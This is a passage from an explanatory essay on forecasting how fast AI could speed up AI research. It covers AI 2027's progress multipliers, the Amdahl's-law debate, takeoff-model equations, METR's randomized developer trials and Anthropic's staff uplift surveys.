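| To superintelligence at every cognitive task | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Whole takeoff | 118 | | 0.86 | 1.7 |

Halving every multiplier doubles the time, but the multipliers don't matter equally. In the first step, halving only the coder's 5 lengthens the time from 0.40 to 0.63 years, while halving only the researcher's 25 lengthens it to 0.52. The company spends most of this step near the lower multiplier, so its length depends more on the authors' own list of guesses than on their surveys. The 25 has its main effect later, because the forecast bases the 250 and the 2,000 on it. Halving those three numbers while leaving the coder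 at 5 extends the whole takeoff to about 1.4 years.

The size of the taste gap has a fairly small effect on how long the second step takes. The step would take about five months if the multiplier for a superintelligent AI researcher were 100, and about two months if it were 2,500. This is because much of the time passes before the multiplier gets near its final value.

Kokotajlo and Lifland list among the forecast's limitations that it doesn't model uncertainty about the multipliers. The staged scenario's interval runs from 8 to 139, but the simulation uses 25 every time. The published date ranges reflect uncertainty about the human-only years, and would be wider if they also included uncertainty about the multipliers.

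Those years are themselves guesses. For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what the coder might lack. They guessed two years if it needed only new training environments, in which it could practise tasks like replicating a paper. They guessed about five if those environments also required much more compute, or if the missing skill raised a new scientific problem, such as learning from less data. They combined these cases into the estimate of four years, which leaves out the 15% chance that the step would take no time.

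The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns. The forecast assumes that humans would already have done 10 years' worth of research, measured at the 2025 pace, when AI matched the company's median researcher, and would need 5 more to match its best. The total would then have grown by a factor of 1.5. The next jump is twice as large, so it needs two more increases of 1.5:

$$15 \times 1.5^2 - 15 \approx 19.$$

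If the earlier jump took 10 years instead of 5, the same rule would give 60. So doubling this one guess more than triples the length of the second step, a larger effect than halving the multipliers. In AXRP's podcast episode *50* (August 2026), Lifland thought the method's biggest weakness was that it is hard to know how to ask about human-only years. His team had used surveys to inform the multipliers but had nothing comparable for the years.

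Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, about the second step. Assuming a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, three of them gave a combined estimate of 11.5 human-only years of work, completed in one calendar year. Dividing the first figure by the second implies an average multiplier of about 12, while the original forecast's 19 years and 0.3 years imply one of more than 60. Dividing medians is crude, and three people is a very small sample, but these forecasters seem to have expected much less acceleration even though they thought there was less work to do.

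### The objection from Amdahl's law

Fitting over a century of human research into a year requires almost every part of the work to speed up. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a response to the forecast, argues that this is unlikely. Developing a model involves collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, running experiments, managing training runs and checking safety, and some of these will be harder to automate than others. The forecast requires a 2,000-fold speedup, but in many systems the slowest parts begin to limit the overall speedup after a twofold gain.

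Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a version of this objection, in which a task that takes 10% of researchers' time limits the speedup to 10. They answer with an imaginary AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, even though carrying them out takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup to 2, but if the chosen experiments are much more valuable, progress could be more than twice as fast. Let $q$ be the amount learned per experiment, compared with before. The multiplier is then

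$$M = q \times \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s},$$

where $p$ is the share of the cycle that AI speeds up and $s$ is how much faster it makes that share. Amdahl's law limits the fraction but not $q$. If AI chose experiments so well that each taught three times as much, progress would be at least three times as fast even if every experiment took as long as before.

This works for any delay that comes with each experiment. A company that needs a third as many experiments also spends a third as much time waiting for them. But it doesn't work for tasks that every improvement requires, regardless of how the company found it. Suppose that making a model good at medicine takes 10,000 answers graded by doctors. Better experiments on algorithms won't shorten the grading unless they lead to a method that needs fewer grades. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect data generated by AI to reduce this kind of bottleneck. That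 is plausible in coding, where a program can check the answer, but less plausible where only an expert can.

Even a small amount of such work makes a big difference to the highest multipliers. If it makes up a share $f$ of the human-only time and goes no faster, while everything else goes $R$ times faster, the multiplier is

$$M = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)/R}.$$

| Share that goes no faster | 5 becomes | 25 becomes | 250 becomes | 2,000 becomes | Whole takeoff |
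|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 250 | 2,000 | 0.9 years |
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 24 | 200 | 670 | 1.0 years |
| 1% | 4.8 | 20 | 72 | 95 | 2.0 years |
| 10% | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.7 | 10 | 13 years |

The objection hardly affects the coder's multiplier of 5 unless a substantial share of the work stays slow. At multipliers of 250 and above, having just 1% of the work stay slow removes most of the speedup, so the largest multipliers depend on nearly all of the work speeding up. A fast takeoff is still possible without them, since two years would be extraordinarily fast.

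### What the critic withdrew

In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, Greenblatt replied that the objection overlooked how Kokotajlo and Lifland define the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to be better than humans at whatever part of the job would otherwise hold it back, so if AI still can't do some essential task, the company hasn't reached the milestone. Greenblatt compared this with pure mathematics, which needs almost no compute. He argued that a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, would surely make progress more than 1,000 times faster, however many different tasks mathematics involves.

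The critic gave an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities and AI is little better than humans at ten of them, which take up 1% of the work. Progress could then be at most 100 times faster. Another comment pointed out that AI workers that are only as good as humans at those ten activities would still do them 30 times faster, which raises the limit to 3,000. The commenter still thought that AI 2027's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, and that these errors partly cancel out.

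In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. The critic had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title and assumed that much of the work of building better models was outside that job. Under the broader definition, which includes that work, the critic thought the milestones might take longer to reach.

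The broad definition therefore moves the difficulty into the estimate of human-only years. If the last few skills are very hard to automate, the first step might take humans 10 or 20 years instead of four, which would be one or two calendar years at the original multipliers. A forecaster who uses the broad definition to justify a high multiplier also has to use it when estimating the human-only years, rather than assuming that AI only has to master experiments.

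The definition also covers only the skill of the workers, which can't by itself speed up work that depends on other things. The critic still doubted that AI could work around fixed supplies of compute, human experts and real-world data, and wanted someone to list everything that goes into building a new model. Lifland replied that the milestones cover what researchers and engineers currently do, and that he would rather treat data collection separately. Treating it separately makes the multiplier easier to define, but a company could then reach a multiplier of 25 while a lack of data kept its models from improving that much faster.

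Another commenter asked the critic to imagine an AI company with far fewer, slower and less skilled researchers, an early form of the SlowCorp comparison. The critic found this helpful but still worried about activities other than thinking, coding and analysing data. By then the two sides no longer disputed Amdahl's law, but they still disagreed about how much work lies outside the experimental loop, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

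Within the loop, the reply about better experiments depends on research taste. It applies little to the superhuman coder, which codes much better than the imaginary AI in the reply but has only ordinary taste. The coder's multiplier of 5 relies instead on using chips more efficiently. Better taste is one of several gains behind the multiplier of 25, and it accounts for the entire increase from 25 to 250. The reply therefore matters most where there is no longer any survey evidence.

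Lifland drew a similar distinction in the AXRP interview. A company with unlimited coding labour could write any experiment instantly but would still have a limited number of chips to run it on, whereas better taste makes every chip more productive. He also said there was little public research on how quickly AI's taste improves as models become more capable, and suggested testing how well models predict the results of experiments. Anthropic's comparison of its models' next steps with its researchers' is one attempt to measure taste, but it counts how often the model's choice looked better and doesn't measure how much more the company would have learned from it.

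## Using survey answers as parameters in a takeoff model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced AI 2027's multipliers and human-only years with one system of equations. Forecasters enter narrower quantities, such as how much better the best researcher is than the median researcher at choosing experiments, and the model calculates the progress multiplier from them.

### From coders to software progress

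The model divides coding into many tasks, each of which humans or AI can do. Extra speed on one task makes up only slightly for slowness on another. If $G_i$ is the labour on task $i$, total coding labour is

$$N = \left(\int_0^1 G_i^{\rho_c}\,di\right)^{1/\rho_c}, \qquad \rho_c = -2.$$

If AI does half of the tasks almost instantly, the human coders move to the other half, and each remaining task gets twice as much labour as before. Total coding labour is then $(0.5 \times 2^{-2})^{-1/2} \approx 2.8$, as if the company had 2.8 times as many coders. Amdahl's law would give 2. If AI did 90% of the tasks, total coding labour would be 32, and Amdahl's law would give 10.

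Adding coders has diminishing returns, so the model converts their number into an equivalent speed, $L = N^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is about 0.5. Having four times as many coders is therefore equivalent to having the original staff work twice as fast.

Coding speed then combines with experiment compute, $C$, to give *experiment throughput*, the rate at which the company gets through experiments:

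$$X = \left(\alpha\,(C^{\zeta})^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $C$ and $L$ are multiples of their starting values, and $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. The exponent $\zeta$ is 0.65 by default, so ten times as many chips count as about 4.5 times the compute. The median estimate of $\rho$ is −0.155, which makes labour and compute weak complements.

Research effort is research taste times throughput, $R = T \times X$. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and one in a thousand reaches 3.7. AI's taste improves as models become more capable, and AI replaces each human whose taste it exceeds. The company's taste is the average over everyone who remains, human or AI. Averaging probably understates the influence of the best people, and the developers had planned to change it but ran out of time.

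Finally, research effort improves software efficiency, $S$:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R\,S^{1-\beta}.$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the faster good ideas become hard to find. Better software and more training compute produce more capable models, which code better and have better taste, and so help improve the software further. At any moment, the progress multiplier is the company's research effort with AI divided by what that effort would be with the same chips but no AI.

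### The ceiling on experiments

With unlimited coding labour and fixed compute, throughput approaches a ceiling of $\alpha^{1/\rho}$, the same kind of ceiling that the compute polls implied. For an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.5, the ceiling is about 87 times the starting rate when $\rho$ is −0.155 but only 4 times when $\rho$ is −0.5.

| Coding speed | Throughput at ρ = −0.155 | Throughput at ρ = −0.5 |
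|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 164 times | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 times | 13 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 times | 43 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | 87 | 4 |

The 164 represents 30 times as many coders, each 30 times as fast ($30 \times \sqrt{30}$). The two columns are far apart at that point, but they are almost identical for a doubling of speed, the kind of change a researcher might have seen. Asking about compute hardly helps either. With a tenth of the chips, the formula gives 0.45 of the usual pace for one value of $\rho$ and 0.41 for the other. With ten times the chips, it gives 2.0 and 1.8 times the usual pace. Respondents to the compute polls disagreed by far more than that, so their answers can't show which column is right.

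The developers' 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, those ends correspond to $\rho$ values of −1 and −0.13. So although the developers chose a $\rho$ of −0.155, they would not be very surprised if unlimited coding labour only doubled the pace of research.

Takeoff can still be fast with a low ceiling, because taste multiplies throughput. If throughput has stopped rising and taste grows in proportion to $S^m$, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$. This rate rises as software improves if $m$ is greater than $\beta$. The developers call this case a *taste-only singularity*, in which AI gets better at choosing experiments faster than good ideas become harder to find.

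It happened in 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters. In his median case, each doubling of the progress multiplier would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. In AI 2027, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. At that rate, if one doubling took six months, all later doublings would fit into the next 14 months, unless progress reached a physical limit first.

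### Where the numbers come from

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The main parameters divide roughly as follows.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Top researcher's taste relative to the median | 3.7 | Judgement, informed by small surveys of researchers |
| How fast AI's taste improves | Varies by forecaster | Data on how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures |
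| Growth in AI's time horizon | Varies by forecaster | METR's measurements, with judgement about whether growth will accelerate |
| Time horizon needed to replace all coders | About 125 years | Judgement |
| Returns to extra coders, λ | 0.5 | Judgement |
| Throughput parameters ζ and ρ | 0.65 and −0.155 | Judgement about how human researchers would fare with different amounts of compute and labour |
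| Today's coding labour with AI | 1.8 times as many engineers | Judgement |

The survey-based figure for taste matters most late in the takeoff. The last row matters earlier, because the developers use it to fit the model to the present.

The model uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of capability. The curve levels off at 105%, so that at some capability AI can do every task. Today's coding uplift fixes a point near the bottom of the curve. The curve reaches 100% at the *Automated Coder*, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the 2025 version, METR's time horizons determined how capable that AI would have to be.

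A survey answer has to be used at the right step of this calculation, because a respondent who says "1.8" might mean the multiplier on the number of engineers, on their speed, or on throughput. The 1.8 here means that AI is worth 80% more engineers. That is equivalent to engineers working 1.34 times as fast (the square root of 1.8), which raises throughput by a factor of only 1.16 when $\alpha$ is 0.5.

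### Why the forecast moved later

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031. This was 3.25 to 5 years later than the corresponding AI 2027 model's forecast, which was September 2028 or January 2027 depending on how the model extrapolated time horizons.

The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the larger delay to a smaller effect from AI assistance before full automation. Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds about a year, treating experiment compute as a separate input adds another, and new parameter estimates account for the rest.

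Some of the two years came from the way AI 2027 interpolated the speedups between the present and the superhuman coder. An AI halfway to the milestone in orders of magnitude of effective compute got half of the speedup on a log scale. If the multiplier is 1.05 at the start and 5 at the end, this rule gives 2.3 at the midpoint. The new model gives a much smaller speedup for partial automation, since humans still have to do the remaining tasks. A bug in the old code also raised these intermediate speedups and accounted for about half of the difference.

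The other cause was that the developers had assumed, without noticing, that a permanent multiplier of 2 would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. In the new model, ideas get harder to find as software improves. If research effort was already growing steadily, doubling it permanently makes software better by a factor that approaches $2^{1/\beta}$, but growth eventually returns to its old rate. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, the company's software would end up 4 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

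These corrections changed the developers' views more than any new evidence about AI did. The old forecast had given its speedups too much weight, and the survey answers themselves had not changed.

Different people can also put different values into the same equations. Kokotajlo's parameters give earlier dates than Lifland's. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) responded to errors in news coverage of the new forecast. The model's website now shows Kokotajlo's parameters by default to reduce confusion.

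### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, who ran METR's simulation of future work, found the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters hard to follow and built a version with 8. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) sets it out. Humans do only the tasks that AI can't, and AI's tasks never hold anything up. If $W$ is the number of human workers and $f$ the fraction of tasks that AI does, then

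$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{W}{1-f}\right)^{a} C^{c}\,S^{1-\beta}.$$

The fraction of work that is automated, $f$, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 1. Kwa assumed it was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which means the existing staff could do the work of 1.33 to 2 times as many people. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. He describes his ranges as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around.

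In Kwa's median simulation, AI research reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035. Part of that increase comes from the company continuing to buy chips and hire people, so it isn't a progress multiplier. His ranges imply that $a$ is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so automating 99% of tasks multiplies progress on fixed chips by only $100^a$, or 1.6 to 5. He found that growth in compute contributes more to research output than growth in labour does.

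The formula also assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Kwa argues that this matters little as long as the ratio of labour to compute changes by only a factor of 10 to 100. One of the AI Futures Model's developers agreed that the simplification was reasonable for Kwa's model but said it was not for theirs, in which AI can take over coding completely and labour can grow much further.

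Kwa's main complaint was about time horizon, which he doubts is defined well enough to set one of the AI Futures Model's parameters. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks even rough estimates of uplift could narrow the range of dates.

In a discussion of the model, Kwa showed how to use survey answers as parameters. Suppose that the share of the work AI could do, $f$, was at most 20% at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, where 37.5% corresponds to an uplift of 1.6. If $f$ follows an S-shaped curve, the natural measure of its growth is the log of the odds, $\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$, which rose by about 0.88 in the year. At that pace, $f$ would reach 95% around the end of 2029. Kwa himself claimed only that data like these count against the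 latest dates.

The 1.6 came from the AI Futures Model's website, but the developer replied that it was out of date and should have been 1.8. With 1.8, the same calculation reaches 95% in the autumn of 2028, more than a year earlier than with 1.6. The developer doubted that uplift would narrow forecasts much until someone measured it better. This example supports both sides, because even rough figures exclude 2049 if the curve has the right shape, but a small correction to one of them moves the date by more than a year.

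### Working out uplift from code

Forecasters could rely less on opinion if they calculated uplift from something a company records. Kwa (2026) tried this in July with Anthropic's report that its staff were merging 8 times as much code as before. If researchers used to spend a share $p$ of their time on coding, and AI doesn't help with anything else, a standard economic formula gives a researcher uplift of

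$$U = 8^{p}.$$

When $p$ is one half, $U$ is 2.83. This value barely depends on whether code can substitute for other kinds of work. If it can, researchers will have shifted their time towards coding, so a smaller gain in speed explains the extra code. If it can't, they will have shifted away from coding, so the gain in speed must have been larger. The shift in time and the difference in speed nearly cancel, and $U$ stays within 3% of 2.83 across a wide range of assumptions.

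The result depends much more on $p$, with a share of 30% giving 1.9 and a share of 70% giving 4.3. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, so the calculation still depends heavily on an informal poll.

The 8 may also be too high, because AI tends to write more lines for the same function and some of the extra code may be for low-value "Cadillac tasks". Kwa estimates, very roughly, that wordier code accounts for a factor of 1.83. If he also assumes that AI helps less with high-stakes code, the uplift falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. His central estimate is 2.5. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

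To convert a speedup in researchers' work into a speedup in research progress, Kwa uses Greenblatt's guess that progress rises with labour speed to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then speeds up progress by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace. Kwa's own model uses an exponent of 0.1 to 0.35, but applies it to the number of workers rather than their speed. If doubling workers' speed has the same effect as quadrupling their number, an exponent of 0.55 for speed is equivalent to about 0.28 for the number of workers, which is within that range.

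### The 2026 updates

In December 2025, Kokotajlo said coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizon if the data existed. The next revision of the forecasts still used time horizons. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was a new version of METR's measurements.

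In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made uplift its preferred method, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. A simple version assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is $u_0$ today and has to reach $u_1$, and the gain doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

$$D \log_2 \frac{u_1 - 1}{u_0 - 1}.$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. These estimates imply that the Automated Coder arrives in 21 months, or about May 2028. The next table changes one estimate at a time.

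| Estimate changed | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 25 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |

The uplift needed at the end, which nobody has observed, matters least to the forecast. The full model gives 32, but using that instead of 20 adds less than four months. By contrast, forecasters who disagree about how much AI helps coders today could be more than two years apart. Estimates of today's uplift include 1.04, from a METR trial, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and 4, from Anthropic's staff.

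The growth rate comes from surveys of the same staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, to 5 months, in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. He suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimate their gains, but argues that this matters less for the trend if the bias hasn't grown much.

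That is right if everyone exaggerates the gain by the same factor, but not if they exaggerate the uplift itself. Dividing both answers by 1.2, for example, gives 1.04 and 3.33, which would mean the gain doubled about every five weeks. Differences between the surveys could also distort the trend, because the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean from another survey.

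In the full model, how uplift changes with capability depends on uplift today, how widely coding tasks differ in difficulty, and the capability at which AI can do them all. The project used to set that capability from time horizons, but can now calculate it from how fast uplift is growing. A reader of the update asked whether this makes sense, since a human who works many times faster is still needed. The model assumes it does, because its curve rises past 100%. Evidence about people working with AI can't confirm that the last few tasks will follow the same curve as the earlier ones.

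### Visible assumptions and precise dates

The methods based on time horizon, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. But the same three forecasters chose the parameters for all three methods, and they concede that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift parameters.

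The forecasters don't fully trust the model's distribution of dates, which covers only the uncertainty its builders thought to include. In August the model's output for Brendan Halstead, its third author, was a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He thought that was too confident and lowered it to 60%. In December Lifland's median was mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages.

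One such mistake was discovered in 2026. Until then, a company in the takeoff model could benefit from better algorithms without first training a new AI model with them. Fixing this slowed the modeled takeoff and made very fast takeoffs less likely. A survey answer of "25 times" might reflect the same oversight, but nobody could find or correct it from the number alone.

Explicit parameters also let forecasters replace opinions with measurements one at a time. After seeing early results from P-Zero Research's test of AI's research taste, Lifland raised the top researcher's advantage from 3.7 to 4 and added about 10% to the rate at which AI's taste improves.

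Direct survey answers can still serve as a check on the model as a whole. The average answer in Forethought's interviews converts to a software multiplier of about 9. With that scenario's increase in coding labour and no change in taste, the throughput formula gave 7.8 with $\rho$ at −0.155 and 3.4 with $\rho$ at −0.5. The comparison is loose, because the interviewees' AI workers could also plan and analyse experiments and the value of $\alpha$ was only illustrative. But it favours the milder bottleneck of −0.155, and a forecaster who prefers −0.5 should be able to explain what those researchers overlooked.

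## Comparing researchers' estimates with controlled trials

The uplift figures that forecasters put into takeoff models describe AI that people already use, so it should be possible to check them. The most direct way is to randomly assign which tasks someone does with AI and which without, then compare the times. METR has run two trials like this with software developers, and knows of no other study that both timed people doing real work and asked them how much AI had helped.

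### A slowdown with early-2025 tools

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. On average, the projects were 10 years old and had more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

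Each developer listed their tasks, split up any that would take more than two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, but they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and noted how long they spent on each task, including changes that a reviewer asked for. METR fixed the list of tasks before the coin flips, so writing more code or picking easier tasks with AI couldn't be mistaken for a speedup.

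The developers finished 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR measured the effect of AI as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1.$$

METR estimated that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and METR corrected for this.

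Everyone had expected AI to save time.

| Who estimated the effect | When | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| The developers | Before each task | 24% less |
| The developers | After the study | 20% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | From a description of the study | 38% less |
| 34 economics experts | From a description of the study | 39% less |
| Measured effect | | 19% more |

The experts knew how the study worked, and METR paid them for accuracy, up to $50 for most and up to $100 for about a third. The trial is a weak test of whether such rewards improve forecasts, because the formula was generous. A forecaster whose predicted ratio was off by 0.5 would still have earned $37.50 of the $50.

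The developers' mistake is more informative because they had timed the work themselves, and METR calculated the 19% slowdown from the hours they reported. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. Their predictions for individual tasks were fairly good. Predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones but still got the effect of AI backwards, which fits Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise.

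METR also labelled what developers were doing in the screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They also spent somewhat more time idle. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which could be why it seemed faster. METR couldn't tell whether they had accepted slower work because it was easier.

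METR found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge people had about them. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported needing to make major changes to its code. The fifth explanation is over-optimism, since people who think a tool is helping will keep using it when it isn't.

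METR could neither confirm nor rule out a common objection, that the developers' inexperience with the tools helps explain the slowdown. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the others, and METR saw no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with it.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, among developers who knew their large, old codebases very well, so it is not an estimate of the effect of 2026 tools. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might already help a lot on small new projects, and that better models might soon speed up the kind of work done in the trial. The earlier experiments they review found speedups of 21% and 56%, but on tasks invented for the experiments, such as writing a very basic web server.

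### Late-2025 tools and the tasks people held back

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 |
| 10 who returned, late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
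| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

METR writes the second result as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time, so these results are easy to misread. The returning developers' estimate went from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes it as essentially unchanged.

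Both late-2025 intervals include zero effect. METR also thinks the estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

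A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take 1.8 hours each and the other three take 12 minutes each. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 13.2, a saving of 34%. If the developer keeps the three 12-minute tasks out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 10%.

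METR shouldn't necessarily have added the missing tasks back in, though, since some may be "Cadillac tasks" with little value. METR suspects that the tasks in both trials fall between what developers would have done before AI and what they choose to do now, so it's hard to say exactly which speedup the trials measured.

The second trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. For all these reasons, METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. After talking to participants, it still thinks AI was probably helping them more in early 2026 than a year before. METR's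 *Progress Report* (2026) goes a little further, saying that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from more recent models.

METR decided to change the design. One option is to run shorter, more intense experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that developers are more willing to follow the rules. Another is to have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. METR could also give everyone the same task, as it later did in its pilot with Fable 5, where nobody had to work without AI.

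Better AI will make these trials harder to run. As AI saves more time, fewer people will agree to work without it, and METR will have to pay those who do for more hours.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Laboratories can instead survey their own staff, which is much cheaper and lets them ask about models that nobody outside the laboratory has used. An early survey by Anthropic found that employees used Claude in 60% of their work and estimated a productivity gain of 50%. Anthropic has since included similar questions in its system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that it publishes with new models.

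| Model | Who answered | Reported productivity with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 people, mostly among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Median 2 times, mean 3.2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 people, including infrastructure and maintenance staff | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 people | Geometric mean about 4 times |

For Opus 4.5, participants tested the model on their own research tasks for over two hours before giving an estimate. Anthropic had decided in advance that the survey would help rule out full automation of a junior researcher's job if the median estimate was below 3x and fewer than half of participants thought the model could do that job. No participant thought it could. Most would rather have given up the new model than Claude Code, the program they used it through, so a rise in reported uplift between surveys doesn't necessarily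 come from a better model.

The estimates also depend on who is surveyed. The median was the same for Opus 4.5 and the newer Opus 4.6, and the mean fell, but Anthropic had deliberately stopped concentrating on its heaviest users by the second survey. If the same people had answered both times, they might well have reported an increase. The 16 answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3 to 8 times, so the mean could shift a lot depending on who replied.

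Anthropic also tested how firmly its staff held their opinions. Five of the 16 said that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could after three months of work on the tools around it. Some of the five had also reported very little uplift, which seemed inconsistent. When Anthropic contacted them, each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. In a separate survey of 18 people about Mythos Preview, one thought that the model was already a replacement, and four gave it an even chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would also fall after follow-up conversations, but it didn't hold any for this survey.

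Those questions were about replacing a person, not about speed. But a short conversation led to nearly a third of the answers to one question being changed or reinterpreted, so the estimates of uplift might change after one too. METR's trial gives more reason to doubt the estimates, because its developers were wrong about tasks they had just finished and timed, while Anthropic's staff had no such record of their work with and without AI.

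### Whether a fourfold gain could double the pace

Anthropic uses these surveys to help judge whether AI has at least doubled the company's rate of progress. The Mythos Preview system card combines many benchmarks into a single capability index and compares the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. The recent rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times as high, depending on where Anthropic put the break between the two periods.

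That appears to be roughly a doubling or more. Anthropic concluded that AI hadn't caused it. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the AI models of the time hadn't helped significantly. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, but has shared the details only with external reviewers. Several employees had claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. In some, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

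Anthropic also argued that a fourfold gain in productivity isn't enough to double the pace, because promising ideas still have to be tested with a lot of compute. It put the multiplier on overall progress below 2, and estimated that reaching 2 would take about ten times as much uplift. If progress rises with uplift to a constant power $e$, this gives

$$40^{e} = 2, \qquad e = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 40} \approx 0.19, \qquad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3.$$

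So Anthropic's own statement implies that AI was making its overall progress about 1.3 times as fast.

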